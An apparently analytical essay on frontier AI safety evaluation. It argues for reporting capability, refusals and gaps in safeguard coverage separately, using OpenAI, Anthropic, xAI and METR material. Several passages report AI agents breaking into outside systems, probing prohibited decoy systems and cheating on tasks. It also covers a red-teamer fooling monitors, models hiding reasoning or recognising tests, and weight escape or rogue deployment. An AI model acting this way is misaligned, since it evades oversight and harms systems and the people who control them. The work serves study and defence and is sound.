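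Google let customers fine-tune two Gemini 1.5 models without restricting the training data. According to Bowen and colleagues, this made the safeguards trivial to remove. Google's published tests covered Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards in place, so they could not show whether offering fine-tuning was safe.

### Four combinations

Bowen and colleagues sort models by what they can do without safeguards and by how reliably they refuse dangerous requests with them. Each combination supports a different decision:

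| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as open weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before releasing a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe as a restricted service, if the weights stay secret and well protected | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards are stronger |

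A refusal test measures only the strength of a model's safeguards, while a capability test measures only the underlying danger. Someone deciding whether to publish the model's weights mainly needs the capability result, because users can remove the refusals, but someone deciding whether to offer it as a hosted service needs both.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme has limits. It covers misuse by people, but not models that might do harm on their own initiative. Failing to find a dangerous capability also does not prove that a model lacks one, since better elicitation might find it.

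To show how the scheme works, the researchers applied it to four models prominent in early 2025. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP. They then had GPT-4o rewrite these as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
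|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 had about the same amount of knowledge, so a capability test alone would not have distinguished them. A refusal test alone would have missed the difference in knowledge among o1, Claude and Gemini, because they complied about equally often.

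If 60% is too high a score for chemistry, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, o1 could be offered as a restricted service, and Claude and Gemini might have been safe even as open weights. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four might have been suitable for release, and GPT-4o's poor refusals were mainly a warning about its successors. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, calls their thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary and says they were chosen to illustrate the method, not to judge the models.

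The measurements could not have supported firm verdicts anyway. A compliance rate of 10 to 15% is only four to six of the 39 requests, so the true rate could be above 20%. The researchers also had no access to versions without safeguards, so they described the released models' multiple-choice results as a lower bound on what unprotected versions could do. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but they would have needed an upper bound to conclude that Claude or Gemini would be safe as open weights.

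The choice of threshold can matter as much in real decisions. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but it means a model can fall below the threshold without any change in its abilities or safeguards.

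### Mistakes in both directions

A dangerous model can look safe if its safeguards are strong. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of hacking capability, Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In attack tests on hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests and Sol refused 59%, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Someone who looked only at these refusal rates would call Astra the less dangerous model. Astra complied with about a fifth as many requests as Sol did. If both models received the same requests, and each failure by Astra did more than about five times as much damage, Astra would cause more harm.

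OpenAI gave Astra and Sol difficult tasks without production safeguards and checked whether they would try to get into prohibited systems. Sol tried to get into decoy systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra kept to its task. On this evidence, Astra is more capable of hacking but less inclined to do it without being asked. It could be more dangerous than Sol if a criminal got past its safeguards, but less dangerous when working on its own.

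Conversely, a weak model can look dangerous because its refusals are poor. In the Safety Gap study, ranking the Qwen models by refusals would have made the smallest look more worrying than the largest, although the smallest had much less knowledge.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 without reporting any safety evaluation, as Bowen and colleagues note. Outsiders could easily send R1 harmful requests and see whether it complied. Even if it had complied with every one, that would only have placed it in the right-hand column of the table. It would not have shown whether R1 could give a weapon-maker much help.

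Poor refusals mattered less for R1 than for a model available only as a service, because skilled users could have removed even good refusals from R1. They still mattered for people who used R1 through an app or lacked the skill to alter it. To decide how worried to be about the release, a government would have needed to know how much R1 added to what people could already do with other open models and a search engine. Calling R1 dangerous because it rarely refused, or harmless because nobody had shown otherwise, would have assumed the answer.

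### The contractor accounts

Companies can also be wrong about where their own safeguards are running. Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges.

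The Next Web traces the gap to a setting intended only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted a reviewer to dangerous conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that someone seeking a weapon could probably have been hired.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people sent in this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served dangerous as well as legitimate purposes. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

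That is fairly good evidence that little harm occurred, though it depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. It is not evidence that the models were harmless without the classifiers, or that the classifiers worked. Little went wrong mainly because few of the contractors seem to have wanted a weapon.

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since changed its February rating for this category from "very low" to "low". The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The February models and classifiers had not changed, but Anthropic had learned that many conversations took place in a configuration it had not assessed.

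Even a small gap in a classifier's coverage can matter more than the quality of the classifier. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of the dangerous exchanges that reach it, but 2% of all traffic bypasses it. If dangerous exchanges are spread evenly across the traffic, about 3% of them get through. A perfect classifier would reduce this only to 2%, and an attacker who discovered the gap could send everything through it. Testing the classifier more thoroughly would not reveal the gap, because the traffic that passes through it never reaches the classifier.

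Anthropic found a second gap after an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had gained access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access the day it learned of it. The company believes that finding the first gap makes it more likely that others exist.

### Use inside the companies

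A company may use a model internally for months, often in a different configuration, before the public can use it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, an October article in *Fortune*, Gioino (2026) reports a warning about this from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI, an AI policy think tank. Chan said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that internal safeguards had in some cases not been in place. He added that, judging from the summer's incidents, the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the models have been used.

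The incidents only partly support Chan. Anthropic's models were running without their public safeguards when they broke into outside systems, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company's models had "reduced safeguards" in the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. But these were hacking evaluations, which testers normally run with the filters off, so they don't show that employees routinely use unprotected models for everyday work. Chan called the missing safeguards only a potential factor in some of the incidents, without saying which.

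The incidents show that evaluating a model also means using it. Switching off the classifiers makes the capability score more accurate but the test riskier, so testers need other protections that don't interfere with the measurement, such as a secure sandbox.

The companies' own accounts provide better evidence for Chan's wider point. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or other internal use involving tools. Later that month, Anthropic wrote that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it now requires. A test of the public version of either company's model would not have measured the risk from these uses.

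OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, which by November covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that it used about 20% as much as the activity it monitored.

### What the companies' rules measure

Under OpenAI's framework, a model's capability without safeguards determines whether it needs special protection. The risk that remains with that protection in place then determines whether OpenAI may release the model.

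To measure capability, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, using the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model as an attacker would. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. If it suspects that the model is deliberately underperforming, it must find a way to prevent the underperformance from affecting the result or assume a cautious upper bound.

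A model that reaches the High threshold needs different safeguards depending on the subject and on who will use it:

| High capability in | Before release to the public | For large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Security controls |
| Hacking | Security controls and safeguards against misuse | Security controls and safeguards against a misaligned model |
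| Improving AI itself | Security controls | Security controls |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews how well the safeguards work and how much risk of severe harm remains. It recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards reduce this risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. OpenAI can count evidence that a model reliably applies human values as a safeguard against misalignment, even when that disposition is part of the model's weights.

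OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and conclude that overall risk does not meaningfully increase.

OpenAI followed this order with Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. That finding alone led OpenAI to tighten security and pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, even though no customer had access. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking features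 to a small group of testers.

The framework was less ready for Astra than this sequence suggests. In 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it still described that update as future work. OpenAI was therefore still working out what a Critical model required when it probably already had one.

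Google DeepMind also uses capability as a trigger for new protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, including version 3.0 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. It describes their capability thresholds as points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new protections, both against theft of the model's weights and in the deployed system.

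xAI, the developer of the Grok models, used to have a much simpler rule. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) made release conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. This measured how well the safeguards worked and took no account of how useful the answers were. A model that answered 4% of the questions expertly would pass, while one that answered 6% with nonsense would fail. The framework also allowed exceptions for vetted users, and a test of the public version's refusals would give no information about the risk from them.

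The same framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. This requirement tested the model's disposition, and the limit was lenient.

xAI no longer includes the 1-in-20 rule in its framework. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) makes release depend on whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", given the probability and scale of harm and the strength of the safeguards. This is closer to what a release decision should consider, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the same questions could have verified an answer rate of less than 5%, whereas "acceptable" leaves much more to the company's judgement.

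### Objections

Residual risk is largely what matters to users of a hosted service, because they normally encounter the model only with its safeguards. But residual risk includes the chance that the safeguards will fail. In the earlier example, Models A and B both caused harm in 1% of cases with their safeguards working. If the safeguards were down 2% of the time, that rate would nearly double for Model A, which attempts harm far more often, and barely change for Model B.

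Another objection is that sufficiently reliable safeguards make the underlying danger irrelevant. Bowen and colleagues discuss a version based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting. On this view, a developer needs only one convincing argument, so it could stop testing once it had shown either that the model lacks dangerous abilities or that its safeguards hold. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help developers prepare for future models and for the worst case.

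A more direct reply is that a safety case applies to a given setting, so a strong one for the public service does not cover the contractors' accounts or the company's own research. The safeguards also need to be more reliable the more harm the model could do without them. A filter that misses 1% of requests may be good enough for a model that gives amateurs slightly better laboratory advice, but far too weak for one that could help them start an epidemic. The objection would succeed if a developer could show that its safeguards would work in every configuration it planned to use and that nobody could steal the weights, but the summer's incidents make that hard to believe at present.

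Basing release decisions on capability alone would keep useful models from the public, as some people worry, because the skills that make a model good at finding software flaws serve defenders as well as attackers. Under its rules, OpenAI also weighs safeguards, and it released Astra despite the Critical rating because it judged them sufficient. Measuring capability can speed up a release by showing that a model with poor refusals can't do much damage. Safeguards can hinder users too. Axios reports that OpenAI warned Astra's may mistakenly flag legitimate work.

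A model's dangerous capabilities matter more when its weights are released openly, because filters and access rules no longer help. Capability alone then comes close to deciding whether to release the model, and a developer might keep a dangerous one private even if most people would have used it well. Tests can help estimate the harm from publishing it, but the developer or a government still has to weigh that harm against the benefits.

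## How reports can keep the two apart

A developer can run the right tests and still publish a result readers can't use if it gives one rating to the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is the fullest public attempt to treat them separately. Its first such report, in February, described its models' traits under one heading and its safeguards under another, then gave each risk a single rating. In August, Anthropic also split the risk from misalignment into factors and argued for a claim about each.

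### Three factors and eight claims

The August report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Its chapter on misalignment deals mainly with Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2. In the chapter, Anthropic considers whether such a model could misuse its access inside an organisation and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code that would help a future model, and a model copying itself out of the company.

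For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the product of the three factors introduced earlier:

risk = P × H × U

P is the probability of the misalignment, H is the expected harm if it occurs, and U is the fraction of that harm that is not prevented. U plays much the same role as f in the formula r = p × f.

Anthropic rates the factors in words, not numbers. Its claims fit together roughly like this:

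| Kind of misalignment | How likely is it? (P) | How much harm would it do? (H) | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has already seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Included in Claim 4 | Likely (Claim 5) |

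Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is good enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Claim 1, which is not in the table, is the premise that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and much of the rest depends on it.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3, that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make it "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave make it "somewhat unlikely", as does a review of how Anthropic trained these particular models. None of the four is enough alone to support "very unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail for different reasons, but the first two both assume that a misaligned model would have shown signs of it. A model that hid its misalignment well could therefore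 defeat both.

Claim 5 depends on repetition. Anthropic argues that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, that some of them would happen where monitors are watching, that the monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then step in. If monitors cover a share c of attempts and detect a share d of those they cover, the chance of catching at least one of n independent attempts is

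1 − (1 − c × d)ⁿ

With five attempts, half of them monitored and 80% of those detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 92%. If the model can hide well enough to reduce detection to 10%, the chance falls to 23%. Mowshowitz also doubts the argument because staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour, so a dangerous attempt might not look different enough to make anyone act.

Repetition also helps only when staff can undo the harm. They can't retrieve a copy of the weights once it has left the company, so Anthropic argues separately that it would notice an escape and limit the damage. Mowshowitz finds this the least convincing part of Claim 5 and sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well.

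### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic changed its rating of misalignment risk over the year:

| 2026 | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | First Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Risk update on Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August | Second Risk Report | Low |

The executive summary of the June system card at first gave the rating as "low", while the chapter it summarized gave "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. The mistake was harmless, but readers had no number they could use to tell which label was right.

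Anthropic attributes the August change, which came from the hacking incidents, to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". The covered risk would still be very low according to the report's claims, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution. Mowshowitz agrees and adds that Claim 8 made this choice unavoidable, because the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts.

A one-word rating can't show which factor changed. The incidents revealed a disposition to disregard other people's systems, which bears on P and H. They also revealed that Anthropic could run exercises with open internet access without noticing, which bears on U. A company would work on training if it thought only P and H had changed, and on monitoring if it thought only U had. Anthropic has done both, but its rating would have been the same whichever had changed.

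### The premise that the other claims share

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain it. The evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests of related skills. Current models are poor at complicated reasoning that they don't write down, at keeping their plans out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at misbehaving only when it would go unseen.

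If Claim 1 is wrong, the estimates of both disposition and safeguards are wrong. The model would behave well for the testers, making their estimate of P too low, and would get past the monitors more often than staff expect, making their estimate of U too low. Anthropic lists this possibility first among the chapter's limitations and, as Mowshowitz notes, accepts that many of the other claims would fail along with Claim 1.

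An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false:

| | Claim 1 is true | Claim 1 is false |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 95% | 5% |
| Probability of unknown pervasive misalignment (P) | 1% | 10% |
| Fraction of harm unprevented (U) | 20% | 90% |
| P × U | 0.2% | 9% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the two cases total 0.64%, and about 70% of that comes from the unlikely case. An analyst who averaged each factor first would multiply 1.45% by 23.5% and get 0.34%, roughly half the correct figure. The formula P × H × U still holds by definition, but U has to be the fraction unprevented *in the cases where the misalignment occurs*, which is 44% in this example.

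The same arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's objection to Claim 6. He thinks that if pervasive misalignment exists and has escaped detection, the safeguards probably haven't dealt with it either. In the example, learning that such misalignment exists would raise the chance that Claim 1 is false from 5% to 34%. Anthropic's wording is consistent with this, because Anthropic calls mitigation only "somewhat likely" and relies mainly on the misalignment being improbable.

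METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) provides some direct evidence on Claim 1. One of METR's researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

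This supports Claim 1 for models that have to plan in writing. It also means the safeguards were strong mainly because the models were weak at a particular skill, so U could rise sharply with a new model even if the monitors stayed the same. The UK AI Security Institute found in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so this concern is not just theoretical.

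The hacking incidents that Anthropic analysed showed no concealment, which is mildly reassuring. But a search finds unconcealed incidents more easily, so most known cases would be unconcealed even if some models did hide what they had done.

### What reviewers made of the argument

METR reviewed the misalignment chapter in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call the review relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questions the methodology but affirms that risk is low.

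Those two judgements are compatible. A reader can believe that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, perhaps because they would need to get too many things right, without believing that Anthropic's argument proves it. The distinction matters for the next model, because Anthropic will reuse the argument and that model may not have the same weaknesses. METR had taken a similar view of another chapter in the February report, on AI that automates research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

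Mowshowitz accepts most of the August conclusions about present models and praises Anthropic for disclosing so much. He objects mainly to the reasoning. On Claim 3, he thinks the alignment assessment could be much weaker if models recognise tests, especially if the model is dangerous, since a dangerous model has the most to gain from behaving well in a test. He also worries that a company that knows how it will measure alignment tends to train towards the measurement. Anthropic had Claude review the risk assessment and printed the review in the report. That review includes the same concern.

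Mowshowitz finds little support for Claim 4 beyond Anthropic's experience so far. On Claim 7, he argues that blocking eight known pathways is good evidence about a ninth only if the company had not designed its defences with those eight in mind. The pathways also assume that a model does harm deliberately. Mowshowitz points to the events at OpenAI, where models damaged the training process mostly as a side effect of cheating on tasks. A chapter about sabotage could leave out that kind of harm, even though it might be just as bad for safety research.

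His most concrete objection is that Anthropic reasons it would have noticed serious misbehaviour, yet it discovered the first hacking incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search. Anthropic's later, wider search partly addresses this, but it doesn't show that routine monitoring would have found the incidents.

### What other proposals and the law require

Bowen and colleagues, who surveyed company reports in early 2025, wanted every developer to publish results from three kinds of test. The first measures dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and the second measures refusals with them. The third measures how easily someone can get around the safeguards, including through fine-tuning services and, for open-weight models, direct access to the weights. Bowen and colleagues would require all three even for a model with no dangerous capabilities, because a more capable successor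 may rely on the same safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues also ask for consistent terms, and Meta's reports on Llama 3.1 show why. Meta wrote that it had found no "meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from the largest model, but did not say whether it had tested the model with safeguards. In its hacking tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", but these models still refused some requests. Under Bowen and colleagues' proposed definition, a model without mitigations refuses nothing.

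European rules come closest to requiring the comparison. The EU's AI Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. The second draft, from December 2024, called for a comparison of each model's risk with and without mitigations, and separate evaluations of capability and propensity. The final Code, published in July 2025, keeps a version of the comparison, in which signatories report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with mitigations compares with the risk when testers have fully elicited the model. Elicitation describes only how hard the testers tried, so a company also needs to state which safeguards it had switched off.

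American state laws focus on procedures and incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. A developer could publish its framework and report every incident on time without releasing results from the same test run with and without safeguards.

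The most informative documents are largely voluntary. Anthropic wrote in its February Risk Report that it had not designed the report to cover every legal requirement and would deal with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised the company's compliance framework for containing no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. But models often run with fewer safeguards in internal use, so a legal document that omits it covers the easier part of the problem.

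METR used a different division in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Between mid-February and mid-March, it assessed whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which copies of an AI run outside the developer's control. URIBurner's summary of the findings, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), reports that the agents plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment.

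Means, motive and opportunity correspond well to capability, disposition and gaps in the safeguards. On means, the agents scored about 72% in a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. On motive, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment, and 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. On opportunity, monitors missed less than 20% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

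Separate findings on means, motive and opportunity show what would lower the risk. Better monitors, for example, would reduce opportunity but not means or motive. Separate findings also help with updates, since a new model can change the means within weeks while the company's monitors stay the same. The scheme's weakness is that its evidence on motive is less direct than its evidence on means, because cheating on a task is very different from wanting to escape control.

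### A form for reporting tests

For each test, a report could state six things: the weights tested, the safeguards running, the tester's access and effort, the result and its uncertainty, the quantity the result bears on, and the configurations it covers. The following entries describe an invented model called Larch, which its developer offers to the public with trained refusals and a classifier that blocks dangerous biology.

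| Weights | Safeguards running | Access and effort | Result (95% interval) | Bears on | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Refusals and classifier | 1,000 disguised harmful requests, as a public user | Useful help with 10: 1% (0.5–1.8%) | Residual risk | The public service |
| Released | Refusals only | The same 1,000 requests, classifier off | Useful help with 400: 40% (37–43%) | The model's own tendency to help | Customers exempt from the classifier |
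| Helpful-only | None | 200 laboratory problems, three weeks of elicitation | Solved 140: 70% (63–76%); experts solve 50% | Capability, as a lower bound | Any configuration, including stolen weights |
| Released | Trained restraint only | 300 simulated office tasks | No severe violations (at most 1%) | Disposition to do unprompted harm | Similar tasks, if Larch doesn't recognise the test |

The first two entries use the same requests, so dividing one by the other shows that the classifier lets through 10 out of 400 useful answers, or 2.5%. The third uses different questions, so multiplying it by the others would not be valid. The last entry has the least certain coverage, and its interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that Larch behaved well because it recognised a test.

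Suppose the developer is considering exempting 200 approved laboratories from the classifier because it keeps interrupting their ordinary work. The second result is the relevant one, since the exemption removes the classifier. If the report contained only the first result, an executive might conclude that the exemption adds little risk, because Larch helps with 1% of harmful requests and approved scientists are safer than the public. But if a criminal took over one laboratory's account and sent 50 disguised requests, the developer should expect about 20 useful answers instead of at most one. The third result suggests that those answers could be better than an expert's.

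The developer therefore shouldn't grant the exemption as planned. It could give the laboratories a narrower classifier that blocks only the most dangerous subjects, then repeat the 1,000 requests and add a fifth entry before opening the service. If Larch had helped with only 12 of the 1,000 requests when the classifier was off, the first result would have been almost the same and the original exemption would have been much easier to defend.

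The third result affects the decision too. If Larch had solved 5% of the laboratory problems after the same effort, a criminal's 20 answers would probably have been worth little. The developer could then have granted the exemption and planned to test again when it released a more capable model.

A form like this works only if it starts with a list of every configuration in use, including untested ones. More detailed reports on the public service would not have revealed the gap in Anthropic's contractor accounts. Larch's developer might have to write "not tested" beside its fine-tuning service and the version its own engineers use. A regulator would then know where to ask questions.

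### Objections to separate reporting

Publishing what a model can do without safeguards might help attackers choose a target. A criminal who reads that Larch beats experts at laboratory problems learns that its safeguards are worth breaking. To limit this risk, Bowen and colleagues suggest that a company either state whether the model crosses a threshold without giving its score, or give the details in confidence to a government institute, which then publishes a summary.

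Reporting only whether a model crossed a threshold reveals less, but readers have to trust that the company set the threshold sensibly and hasn't moved it. Disclosing results confidentially keeps the details available to someone who can check them. In most cases an overall score seems unlikely to help an attacker much, compared with the questions, the model's answers or the elicitation methods. SecureBio published the score that GPT-6.2 Astra got without biological safeguards, and readers can learn a good deal about the danger from it without learning how to cause harm.

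Companies also withhold information for reasons unrelated to attackers. In April, Anthropic said it had redacted parts of its risk update on Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and it made the full text available to an internal Stress-Testing Team. That team can check the argument, but it answers to the company that made it. A report would be easier to judge if the company gave a reason for each redaction, so that readers could see how much it had withheld for safety and how much for business.

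Testing without safeguards can cause the harm it is meant to measure, as the summer's hacking incidents showed. Anthropic reports that in the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access while its safeguards against hacking were off. Bowen and colleagues also foresaw that thieves would want to steal helpful-only versions, so they propose keeping such versions under strict security and limiting access to them.

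A secure sandbox reduces the risk to outsiders, but testers can't observe how a model behaves on the real internet without connecting it. They must either accept a less realistic simulation or connect the model and have someone watch and stop the run if necessary. Skipping the test doesn't remove the danger if customers or employees will later use the model with internet access.

Separate numbers can also look more exact than they are. Suppose experts who apply Anthropic's formula agree only that P is between 1% and 10%, and that U is between 10% and 90%. Even with H fixed, the highest estimate of risk is 90 times the lowest. Someone who multiplied the midpoints would get a precise figure with very little evidence to support it.

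Words like "low" avoid false precision but hide disagreement, since two people can both call a risk low when their estimates differ by a factor of 100. It is better to give numbers for what someone has counted, such as 10 useful answers out of 1,000, and ranges with reasons for what someone has judged, such as the probability of a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen. A developer can then show which uncertain factor matters most to the conclusion without pretending to know its value.

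### Outsiders with inside access

A form is only as reliable as the person who fills it in, and the developer usually knows far more than anyone who might check it. Bowen and colleagues proposed that safety agencies receive every version of a model, including those without safeguards, under strict confidentiality. They pointed out that Article 92 of the EU's AI Act already lets the authorities evaluate models directly and see source code where necessary.

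In September 2026, Amodei promised to go further by giving embedded outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

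Such access would help most with the parts of the form that outsiders can't otherwise verify. An evaluator who sees internal traffic can find out which configurations exist and whether the classifiers are running in each one. METR's test of Anthropic's monitors, for example, found that their strength depended on reading an agent's notes, which nobody could have learned from public documents.

METR's later work on automated research shows both the value and the limits of access. For a high-access assessment in October, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The access therefore led to a public disagreement as well as an endorsement.

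Readers can't fully judge that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose where Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silent redaction, but the public must still trust METR's interpretation of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible readings.

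Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on such trust. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and thinks outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists without a stake in the industry could help set standards, and everyone could tell competent evaluators from lenient ones. She also thinks talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. An entry such as "useful help with 10 of 1,000 requests, refusals and classifier on" is at least specific enough for evidence to disprove it.

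Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

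METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the charge that it is too close to the company, but METR still lacks a bank supervisor's authority. An AI company can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, but their value for this purpose will depend on whether auditors ask for results from every configuration, including those with the safeguards off.
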